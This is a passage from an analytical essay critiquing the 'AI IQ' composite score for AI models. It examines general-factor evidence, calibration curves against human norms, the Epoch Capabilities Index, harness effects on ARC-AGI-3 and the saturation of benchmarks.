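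A model's size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Larger models tend to do better at most tasks. In the 2023 data, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factors in such studies are largely stand-ins for size. Scores on 19 kinds of reasoning task from a public leaderboard of open models had an average correlation of 0.64 with one another, which fell to 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size predicted. By the formula, the minimum share for a single component drops from about two thirds to about half. Size therefore explains some of the general factor, but much of it remains unexplained.

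Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found a similar result with more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the same leaderboard. They compared six structures and preferred one with a general factor plus a smaller factor for each benchmark. The general factor rose steadily with model size, even after they controlled for differences in training and in who had submitted the model. Most of the smaller factors had little or no stable relation to size.

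Their sample is also less varied than its size suggests. Many of the 4,000 entries are modified copies of a few base models, made by extra training or by merging one model with another. This is like testing several thousand people who belong to a few dozen families. Hardy and colleagues adjusted for some of this, but a study that counts each copy as a separate test-taker will overstate the certainty of its result.

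Release date has a similar effect. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, and the date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance. He then repeated the analysis on how much better or worse each model did than expected for its date, and the general factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. That is still high, but it is based on 19 models, and adjusting for date does not adjust for size, since companies release small and large models in the same month.

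Epoch AI gives a related warning about training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. The median correlation between two benchmarks in its data is 0.73, and it is nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for those of the same kind (0.79). But some benchmarks include models released six years apart, and these will rank the same way on almost any test. The order may well differ on a benchmark that covers only recent models.

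A defender of AI IQ can reply that the cause doesn't matter. If more parameters and computing power make a model better at nearly everything, a score that reflects them still predicts what the model can do. This is a good reply for a comparison between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.5, but a much weaker one for a choice between two large models released in the same season, which is the choice most buyers face. When Hardy and colleagues replaced the leaderboard's average with their estimate of the general factor, about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did.

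Krakauer goes further and suggests that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, one component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 onward. The later group had only four models, which he acknowledges is far too few to support a trend. He also reports that after he removed the general factor, the remaining correlations between five benchmarks were mostly negative, averaging −0.24. But subtracting a shared average from five similar scores produces an average correlation of about −0.25 by arithmetic alone, so this result is weak evidence of trade-offs between skills.

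Other analyses offer better evidence of specialisation. Besides the general component, Epoch AI found a weaker one that separated models good at working with tools from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's models were at one end, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". After accounting for general ability, Hardy and colleagues found that some training practices associated with better instruction-following were also associated with worse results on a test of reasoning about long stories.

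The Claudiness article uses this to ask why models have a general factor. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores would look nearly the same in both cases. On tasks that no developer has trained for, however, a high composite score would be informative in the deep case and of little use in the contingent one. Anthropic's focus on coding without a matching lead in mathematics is some evidence for the contingent case, though the article calls it weak.

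### Why the R² charts cannot settle it

Charts on Shea's site compare models' scores in each dimension with their composite IQ. Each chart gives an R², the share of the variation in the dimension scores that a straight-line fit to the composite accounts for. The composite is the average of the dimensions, so each chart partly compares a dimension with itself, and a high R² does not prove that AI has a general factor.

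The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose there are five dimensions, as in the version of 28 May 2026, with equally wide spreads of scores and the same correlation between every pair:

| Correlation between any two dimensions | R² between two dimensions | R² between one dimension and the average of the other four | R² between one dimension and the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
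| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

Even if the five dimensions were unrelated, every chart would have an R² of 0.20. With the four dimensions used at launch, it would be 0.25. The standard remedy in psychology is to compare each part of a test with the total of the other parts. Epoch AI acknowledges the same effect in its own index, which has a median correlation of 0.90 with its component benchmarks, compared with 0.73 between the benchmarks themselves.

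Estimating missing scores is a further problem, because a point based on an estimate partly reflects Shea's rule for filling gaps. If he copies the score of a predecessor that was somewhat weaker at everything, the new point will fit the general pattern whether or not the model does. His cap on estimates could also push a point away from the line, so the overall effect may go in either direction. Epoch AI's analysis has a similar weakness, because it fills gaps using the scores of the five most similar models, which probably makes the data look a little more orderly than they are.

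Even without the overlap and the estimates, the chart would still include models from both 2023 and 2026. Composite scores run from about 75 to 136, and across a range that wide, scores on almost any two useful skills will rise together.

### Jaggedness

When Shea launched the site, critics said AI was too uneven to have an IQ, mostly referring to differences among a single model's abilities. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Melanie Mitchell writes that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. For example, she cites a study in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple word problems, and several models did dramatically worse.

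This claim conflicts with the correlations above if it is about comparisons between models, but it is much stronger if it is about what to expect from a single model. A general factor means that if model A beats model B at mathematics, A will probably also beat B at reading pictures, but both could still be brilliant at mathematics and poor at reading pictures.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a jaggedness index to measure how unevenly a model performs across tasks. They express a model's result on each task as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average, the same z that underlies an IQ score. The index is the standard deviation of these z values across tasks. A model with the same z on every task has an index of 0.

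Their worked example uses two tests that are also in AI IQ. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average contestant on the AIME mathematics contest and 1.02 below the average person on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. On the IQ scale, these results equal about 130 and 85. Their average is 107, which is far from both. The true gap is wider because AIME contestants are already a small elite. The jaggedness index for the two tasks is 1.50.

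For the next version, Gemini 3 Pro, the corresponding IQs were 134 and 107, and the index fell to 0.91. A model with a perfect AIME score and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the level the best models had reached by November 2026, would have an index of 0.50. Part of this decline is real improvement on a former weakness. But a model near the top of both tests can't have a large gap between its scores, so jaggedness on old benchmarks will tend to shrink regardless of how uneven models are on other tasks.

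Researchers still find weak spots in AI models when they design new tests to look for them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers tested 18 models on them several times.

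The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model got credit for a family only if it answered every variant correctly on every repeat, their average fell to 85.8%. Weaker models' scores fell much further, and for one the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points. Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

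The drop from 97% to 86% is smaller than random errors would produce. If a family requires 16 correct answers (four variants, four tries each) and errors are random, a model that is right 97% of the time would complete only about 61% of families. The top models' errors must therefore be concentrated in certain families. They made errors in roughly one family in seven, and within those families about one answer in five was wrong. A user would find such a model dependable on most simple questions and erratic on a few, with no obvious way to tell which.

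Kelly and colleagues chose the questions to expose failures, so the results don't show how often a model gets an ordinary easy question wrong. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 had failed it and reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd. People would also make some mistakes in 16 answers. But a reader who saw 136 beside a model's name would expect it to count mugs reliably, and a person with that score almost certainly could.

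Such failures don't show that a model lacks general intelligence, either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but don't prove that people are stupid. They don't count a puzzle score as evidence of broad humanlike ability, or an absurd mistake as evidence against broad ability of another kind. This is fair, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to use an IQ estimate to decide what to entrust to a model.

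### Predicting real work

Human IQ scores are useful because they predict performance outside the test. For AI models, one of the closest equivalents to a job is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects in which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the human professional's.

Anthropic published new results on 9 November 2026. Its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21%. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

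The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months fits the idea of a general factor. Models also improved on almost every benchmark in that time, and those gains would have correctly predicted the direction of change in freelance work. The gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra is harder to predict from a general score. Fable 5.2's predecessor and the vision version of GPT-6 Astra both got perfect scores on the Mensa Norway test in September, yet two months later Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects to a professional standard as GPT-6 Astra. Some of that gap may be due to improvements since the earlier Fable, and a test on which both models get full marks can't rank them. The figures also come from one of the competing companies, which chose the effort setting for its own model.

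The best model fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten, although AI systems had already earned perfect marks at the Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who took such marks as a sign of very high human intelligence would probably have expected better. The standard is high, though, because each project compares the models with a person who does that kind of work for a living, and presumably no one person could do all the projects.

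None of this tests Shea's composite directly, because his available scores predate these models. A direct test would measure whether, among a dozen models of similar size and date, those with higher composite IQs did better on freelance projects that none of their developers had seen.

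## Whether a point on the scale means what it means for a person

Even if composite IQ predicted freelance work well, a model's IQ score might not mean the same thing as a person's. A person with an IQ of 136 has scored higher than about 121 of every 122 people on the same test. Making the same comparison for GPT-5.5 would require knowing how people score on the benchmarks it took, and nobody knows this for most of those benchmarks.

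### What would justify a calibration curve

A test publisher does not choose how many IQ points a result is worth. It gives the test to a norm sample and works out the answer from the results. Shea could do the same with an AI benchmark. If people's scores on it roughly followed a bell curve, he would need only their average and their standard deviation (SD):

implied IQ = 100 + 15 × (model's score − people's average score) / SD

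The average human score determines which score maps to an IQ of 100, and the standard deviation (SD) determines how steep the curve is. Suppose people average 60% and a model gets 98%. If the SD is 15 percentage points, the model's implied IQ is 138. If the SD is 25 points, the implied IQ is 123. A human average without a measure of spread is therefore not enough to justify a curve.

Human results could also show where to set a test's ceiling. If one person in ten gets full marks, a perfect score shows only that a model is in the top tenth, which starts at an IQ of 119, so low ceilings are reasonable for easy tests. But Shea also lowers the ceiling for tests that are open to contamination. No data on people could justify that, because contamination makes a model's score less trustworthy without changing how many people could have earned the same score honestly. He could give the test less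 weight or the result a wider margin of error instead of lowering the IQ that a high score earns.

### The ARC puzzles and the people who tried them

Of the 12 launch benchmarks, the two ARC tests have some of the best data on how ordinary people score. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs them, put the average human score at 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1. If the people tested were typical, 60% on ARC-AGI-2 should correspond to an IQ of 100.

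The 60% is less firm than it looks. Chollet and colleagues report several success rates from the same human study, and the article *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* derives a lower one from their chart of how many people solved each task:

| Human result on ARC-AGI-2 | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Share of the final tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Success rate on the final tasks, averaged by task |
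| 66% | Share of all attempts on the final questions that succeeded |
| 62% | The same, including questions the makers later dropped |
| 60% | "Average" in ARC Prize's launch table |
| 53% or lower | Estimated average on the tasks that ARC Prize uses to score AI models |

The human average chosen for a test affects its calibration curve. If human scores had an SD of 20 percentage points (an invented figure), lowering the average from 60% to 50% would add 7.5 points to every model's implied IQ on this test.

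The way the organisers paid people also affects the result. Participants had 90 minutes and received $115 to $150 for coming, plus $5 for each task they solved. A task counted as attempted only after they had looked at it for five seconds. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault, in *Nobody is Doing AI Benchmarking Right*, object that people had a reason to skip whatever looked hard, so the 66% describes easy-looking tasks. They conclude that the fair average could be anywhere between 0 and 66%. That range is too pessimistic, since the median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes and most people were evidently trying. The payment could also have lowered the scores, because someone who gave up on a hard task after a minute to look for an easier one was recorded as failing a task they might have solved with more patience.

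*H-ARC* (2024) tested people on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. Their average score was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. The human average in ARC Prize's launch table matches the three-attempt figure, but the AI models in that table had two attempts.

Even a perfect average would give little information about the top of the scale. A representative group the size of ARC-AGI-2's 407 participants would include only about three people with an IQ of 136 or more. Each participant attempted only about 33 of the 1,848 candidate questions, and different people saw different ones. A curve based on this study would be guesswork at the level where the best models are. A sample with 100 people at or above 136 would need about 12,200 participants, and the attendance fees alone would be at least $1.4 million at ARC Prize's rates.

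The participants may also not have been typical. Chollet and colleagues tested members of the general public in San Diego. They found no clear link between performance and occupation, mathematical background or experience with puzzles, and took this as a sign that the tasks measure general problem-solving. The same result could also have occurred if the participants were too similar for a link to show.

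### Tests that only experts can attempt

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in the subject get about 70% right on GPQA Diamond, the science test. That score is hard to convert to an IQ because it depends on training as well as intelligence. A chemist who answers 70% of the chemistry questions has studied chemistry for years, while an equally intelligent lawyer might do little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

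FrontierMath and CritPt are even harder, and neither appears to have results from ordinary people. Nearly all adults would presumably score zero on both. If 1 in 1,000 adults could solve at least one FrontierMath problem, a score of zero would fit any IQ below about 146, and every higher score would correspond to an IQ above that. A curve built this way would give many models far higher IQs than Shea does. Building it would also repeat the mistake of inferring IQ from the rarity of an achievement, because most of the other 999 adults never studied the mathematics.

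So human norms can't supply a sensible curve for these tests, however much anyone spends on collecting them. Shea's curves for these tests are better understood as his opinion of how impressive each score is. An informed opinion can be useful, but it doesn't show where a model would rank among people.

### Which people should set the scale

Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault want benchmark makers to publish the full range of scores from a representative sample of the population. Most makers publish one "human performance" figure or none. Without the full range, they argue, readers can't tell whether a model that beats the average person by 20% is level with the 60th percentile or above geniuses. For tests on which most people would score near zero, they would accept results from groups whose place in the population is roughly known, such as mathematics undergraduates and postdocs.

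*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes a similar procedure. People and AI systems would do the same private tasks with the same instructions and tools. The human sample would match the adult population demographically but include only people with at least an upper secondary education. The researchers would then calculate the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms on each of ten abilities, including memory, attention and social cognition. They would report all ten results as a profile, so a weakness in one ability would remain visible.

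The choice of population changes the scores. Suppose all adults average 50% on a test and those who finished secondary school average 55%, with an SD of 20 points in both groups. The same answers would give a model an implied IQ 3.75 points lower on a scale based on the second group than on one based on all adults. Neither scale would be wrong, but a reader would need to know which one a score came from. Shea's scale has no stated population, because he didn't derive it from one.

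Romero and colleagues would use the whole world's population as the comparison group. Nobody can test that group, so they asked language models to estimate its results. They gave a model a test question, a description of the people who had answered it and the share who got it right, and asked what share of all people alive would get it right. To check the method, they had models predict a full group's results from those of a subgroup. The typical error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of verbal and number-series questions, but 12 to 16 on an international school test in mathematics and science. On the school test, the models' predictions correlated with the true results at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroup's unadjusted results correlated with them at about 0.83. So the adjusted estimates can be worse than the unadjusted results, and nobody can check the estimates for the whole world.

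Their study still gives reason to be cautious about difficulty scales that people set by hand. It started from existing scales for 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. The designers of those scales intended each step up in difficulty to cut the share of people who succeed to about a tenth of what it was. After calibration, a step on the "volume" scale cut the share to about 1/32, a step on the knowledge scale cut it to about a fifth, and a step on the comprehension scale barely reduced it. These figures are rough because they depend on the language models' estimates. But the steps came out very unequal even though the designers had written detailed rules for every level, so Shea's curves could easily have errors of the same kind.

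### Whether models find the same questions hard

A norm table also relies on the assumption that someone who can answer hard questions can answer most of the easy ones, which is usually true of people. In a vocabulary test, for example, rare words are harder than common ones, so the point at which a person starts to fail is a fair measure of their vocabulary.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues wrote a vocabulary test for AI models with 184 words, most of them rare. The models did about as well on the rare words as on the common ones. Unlike a person's mistakes, theirs did not show where their vocabulary ended, so a score of 95% would mean something different for a model than for a person.

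Romero and colleagues accept that different problems could be hard for people and for machines, but argue that their errors are correlated, given a good measure of difficulty. They cite work on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, in which models failed more often as the problems got harder by human standards. Difficulty can match on some tasks and differ on others. Long sums are hard for both people and models, but rare words are not hard for models, which learn from far more text than anyone could read. A human-normed curve could therefore be reasonable for some of Shea's benchmarks and misleading for others, so someone would have to check each one separately.

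### What Shea has published about the curves

At launch, the site showed the shape of each calibration curve but not its exact formula or the underlying data. VentureBeat pointed to these pictures in reply to Pressureangle, the X user who had complained about transparency. But Pressureangle had also objected that the site never fully disclosed how Shea created or validated the curves, and the pictures don't show that. A reader can see from a picture that a score of 50% corresponds to, say, an IQ of 110, but not why it is 110 rather than 100 or 125. The exact formulas wouldn't explain this either, though publishing them would let outsiders change a curve and see which models move on the scale.

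### How a curve can decide the ranking

An invented example shows why outsiders would want to do that. Model A scores 90% on one test and 40% on another, and model B scores 60% and 65%. Both tests start with the curve IQ = 80 + 0.5 × score. Then the scale's author decides the first test is too easy and compresses its curve to 80 + 0.3 × score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1, original curve | 125 | 110 |
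| Test 2 | 100 | 112.5 |
| **Average** | **112.5** | **111.25** |
| Test 1, compressed curve | 107 | 98 |
| Test 2 | 100 | 112.5 |
| **Average** | **103.5** | **105.25** |

Model A leads by 1.25 points under the original curve, but model B leads by 1.75 after the compression, even though both models' answers are unchanged. The models tie when a percentage point on the first test equals about 0.42 IQ points, and their results don't show whether the true value is higher or lower.

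Data on people could settle whether A or B leads. One SD among people equals 15 IQ points, so a percentage point on a test equals 15 divided by the SD of people's scores. If that SD were 30 percentage points on the first test, each percentage point would equal 0.5 IQ points and A would lead. If it were 40, each would equal 0.375 and B would lead. The compressed value of 0.3 would need an SD of 50, which is possible only if half the people got everything right and the other half got everything wrong. A straight line as flat as the compressed curve could therefore hardly come from human results, and could only reflect the author's distrust of the test.

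### Whether "60 points of progress" is a quantity

The rise from GPT-4 Turbo to the best models of 2026 can be called a gain of 60 points only if the scale does more than rank models correctly. An ordinal scale only puts things in order, while on an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences also stand for equal amounts.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, solve 20%, 50% and 80% of a benchmark. Here are three curves that someone might draw for it:

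| | 20% | 50% | 80% | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve 1 | 90 | 105 | 120 | Steady |
| Curve 2 | 90 | 112 | 120 | Slowing |
| Curve 3 | 90 | 98 | 120 | Speeding up |

All three put the models in the same order and agree on the total gain, but they differ on the pace of improvement. The percentages don't settle the matter, because they depend on which questions the benchmark's makers happened to include. If the makers had written more questions of medium difficulty, the second model's lead over the first would probably have been larger.

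Temperature avoids this problem because it appears in physical laws, such as the one for how gases expand, and readings from a thermometer with unequal degrees would not fit those laws. AI capability appears in no such law, so there is nothing to check the size of a point against. On this argument, AI capability has no natural unit, and "60 points" may not be an amount of anything.

Time looks like a possible unit. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the task length, measured by how long people take, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points on its capabilities index roughly matched a doubling of this "time horizon" when the index was launched. GPT-5.5 is 32.7 index points above GPT-4 Turbo. If the relation held throughout, that is six and a half doublings, or a roughly ninetyfold increase in task length. The same progress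 comes to about 60 points on Shea's chart. Although an hour is a real unit, a model that can do two-hour tasks isn't obviously twice as capable as one that can do one-hour tasks. The length of a task also depends on who does it, and Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault criticise METR for reporting just one human completion time per task.

Romero and colleagues are more hopeful. They point out that many units began as conventions, such as the metre, which was originally a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator. They think researchers could define units of mental ability in a similar way. This is a good answer to the complaint that a scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary, but equal steps also require a rule for what one step means. Romero and colleagues' scale has such a rule, since each step divides the share of people who succeed by the same number. The IQ scale has one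 too, because 15 points always equal one SD among people.

If Shea's curves came from human data, 60 points would mean four human standard deviations, which is a definite difference in rank among people. Without such data, the scale gives only the order of the models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose curves Epoch AI fits to data, depends on three quantities, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. Each model has a capability, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is on the same scale, and a slope. The score a model should get on a benchmark is

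expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Far below that level it approaches zero, and far above it approaches 100%, so the curve has the shape of an S. The slope determines how quickly the score climbs in between. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
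|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The steeper benchmark better separates models near its own level but soon becomes useless for stronger ones. At GPT-5.5's ECI of 158.7, the formula gives about 94% on ARC-AGI and 74% on WeirdML.

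Overlapping results let Epoch AI compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark with a slope of 0.1, and a newer model scores 88%. By the formula, the newer model is 20 points ahead. On a hard benchmark with the same slope, the newer model scores 50% and the latest model scores 73%, which puts the latest model 10 points above the newer one. The latest model is therefore 30 points above the old one, although they have no test in common. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes combining about 40 benchmarks this way. The number has since grown to 59, and the index now covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. In practice, a computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, looking for the values that best fit all the results.

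Epoch AI also has written rules for decisions that Shea builds into his curves. It rescales multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, which turns 70% on GPQA Diamond into 60%. On the old FrontierMath Tier 4, where it found errors in 40% of the problems, it treats 60% as full marks. If a model has several scores on a benchmark from different settings, the highest one counts. A model needs at least four benchmark scores to get an ECI. Epoch AI doesn't fill in missing scores with estimates meant to lower a model's result.

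Each ECI comes with a range that has a 90% chance of containing the true value, if the assumptions behind the formula are right. GPT-5.5's range is about five ECI points wide and gpt-oss-20b's is about 12, or roughly 10 and 22 IQ points by the conversion used earlier for the launch scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no range, because Epoch AI fixes their scores and measures every other model relative to them.

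The ECI includes nine of Shea's 12 launch benchmarks, all except AIME (Epoch AI uses mock versions of that contest), SciCode and CritPt. The two scales therefore agree closely partly because they share benchmarks, which limits the ECI's value as a check on Shea's scores.

Fitting the curves to data still requires assumptions. Epoch AI represents each model's capability with one number, so a specialist that is excellent in its own field may get a low ECI. Separate scores for subjects such as mathematics partly make up for this, and a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. Epoch AI also assumes that every benchmark follows the same kind of S-curve. It calls its scale linear and says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the equal steps come from the formula, which counts a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain as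 one from 73% to 88%, or from 88% to 95%. A different S-curve might fit the results about as well and space the models somewhat differently. The ECI is better than AI IQ at showing which models are ahead and how certain the ranking is, but its points aren't a natural unit either.

The ECI also gives no human rank, and people fit poorly on a scale made for models. The volunteers in the *H-ARC* study averaged 60.2% on ARC-AGI-1 with two attempts. If the ARC-AGI figures above apply to the same tasks, the formula gives the average volunteer an ECI of about 147, just below GPT-5. By the earlier conversion, that is an IQ of about 115, when the average person should have 100, although the volunteers may have been somewhat better than average at puzzles. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same people would score close to zero, and the formula would place them far below GPT-5. The average person has no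 single position on this scale, because the puzzles are easier for people, relative to models, than the exam questions are.

### Starting from a theory of human abilities

Shea and Epoch AI both start from the benchmarks already available. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is instead based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of how human mental abilities divide into broad groups such as reasoning, memory and perception. The paper aims to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as matching the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It covers ten groups of abilities and adapts tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 57%.

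This approach has a clear advantage over a composite of AI benchmarks because a list of human abilities includes some that developers may prefer not to test. Current models turned out to be severely weak at storing long-term memories. None of Shea's 12 launch benchmarks was designed to test this ability, so the weakness could hardly have lowered a model's composite IQ.

The percentages still don't show how a model ranks among people. GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of adults, or that 57% of the work towards AGI is done. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that the proposal, like other earlier efforts, lacks robust comparisons with human performance.

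## Whether the scale can keep up with new models

Even calibration curves based on good human data would stop working once the best models answered nearly every question. In the week of the launch, Connor Forsyth pointed to this problem in a post on X, which VentureBeat quoted: "ARC AGI 3 disagrees." ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the ARC series, was not among the 12 Shea used. Shea concedes in the site's documentation that "benchmarks become stale" and calls his method "a living document".

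### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 100%

The two older ARC tests show a model some solved examples. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts the model into a small turn-based game without instructions. The model has to try actions to work out what they do and what counts as winning, and then plan its moves. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored under 1% at first. The best was Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with 0.50%. Two months later, Shea's chart gave the same model an IQ of about 129.

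People did much better. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two testers beat each game, although some games were much harder than others. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only six of the twelve who tried another did.

Forsyth therefore had a good point in May, although the scoring rule exaggerated the gap. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that the rule squares the ratio of a person's steps to the model's. If a person needs 10 steps to solve a puzzle and a model needs 100, the model gets (10/100)², or 1%, even though it solved the puzzle.

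The scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model retains between requests. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model retains only the notes it writes. In July 2026, OpenAI instead kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can keep using it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

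In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms this score for the "Provider Adapter" set-up, which uses OpenAI's memory features, but the model's best score in the standard harness was 62.7%.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
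| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Many reports nevertheless compared the 99.9% it scored with the adapter to the 7.8% GPT-5.6 Sol scored with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW had printed this comparison too, and gives the fair one as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

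François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argued in the spring that models do well only when people build elaborate software around them, and that the intelligence is then partly in the software. His objection has some force against a harness written for these games, but less against OpenAI's two settings, which are general features any customer can use. The standard harness is better for comparing developers under equal conditions, while the adapter is closer to what a buyer would get.

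If Shea used ARC-AGI-3, he would have to choose between the results with and without the adapter. On a hypothetical curve that gives 0.6 IQ points per percentage point, GPT-6 Astra's implied IQ would be 22 points higher with the adapter. At a weight of 1/15, that would raise its composite by about 1.5 points, more than the gap between second and third place at launch.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapter in December, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). By then, Forsyth's example was much weaker evidence that the best models lack some basic human ability. It instead showed how quickly a new test becomes too easy, since only about six months passed between the launch of ARC-AGI-3 and the first near-perfect score. In the standard harness, the test could still separate the leading models in September.

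### The launch tests by late 2026

A benchmark can still be useful when models score high on it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the best models score close to the highest score observed and the differences between their scores are no longer statistically reliable. The table applies this definition to five of Shea's launch tests, using results OpenAI published in September for four to six leading models.

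| Launch benchmark | Weight in the launch composite | Best score | Gap between best and worst model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 12.5% | 98.5% | 1.0 point |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (corrected set) | 6.25% | 97.6% | 24.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 8.3% | 96.0% | 3.4 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 12.5% | 95.0% | 5.8 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 8.3% | 65.0% | 7.8 points |

ARC-AGI-1 and GPQA Diamond meet both conditions, or come very close. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose most dramatically. The Chinese outlet QbitAI put the best score at about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems explains part of the increase to 97.6%, but it can't explain most of it. The tier still separates GPT-6 Astra from the other models in the table, the best of which scored 87.8%, but it can't 
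distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a stronger successor, because GPT-6 Astra missed only about one problem in 40.

The four tests with best scores of 95% or more made up about 40% of the launch composite. They include both tests in the abstract dimension, the part of AI IQ that most resembles a human IQ test.

By late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* listed GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, CritPt and AIME 2025 as legacy tests. All five correspond to entries on Shea's launch list, and three of them made up his whole academic dimension. A sixth legacy test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, is a later version of the Terminal-Bench test he used.

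A legacy test may not be saturated. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam in OpenAI's table was only 65%, but Artificial Analysis replaced the test in its index with a refined selection of 1,000 questions, on which the leading model scored 68%. The main improvement was probably in the quality of the questions. CritPt more clearly contained problems that were too easy. Seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 problems in its revised version on all five attempts, so Artificial Analysis counts only the other 40.

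OpenAI did not include SWE-bench Verified in the coding results it published for GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis does not run the test. This suggests that developers no longer treat it as a leading test of coding, but it is weak evidence of how high scores on it have risen. In Vals AI's October results, some models, including Grok 4.7, still had plenty of room to improve on ProofBench.

### Keeping the tests or replacing them

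If Shea keeps a saturated test, it still counts towards the average but can no longer measure improvement. Suppose a new model gains 10 implied IQ points on every launch test that still has room for improvement, and nothing on the four tests where the best models already score 95% or more. Its composite would rise by only six points. A reader of the progress chart would think AI development had slowed by 40%, but the apparent slowdown would come entirely from the saturated tests. The best models would also score close together near the ceiling, so their abilities would seem to be converging.

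Replacing the tests gives the top models room to score higher again, but it makes new scores hard to compare with older ones. Shea had already made such a change by 28 May 2026, going from 12 benchmarks to 18. A revision can change the distances between models even if it leaves their order almost untouched.

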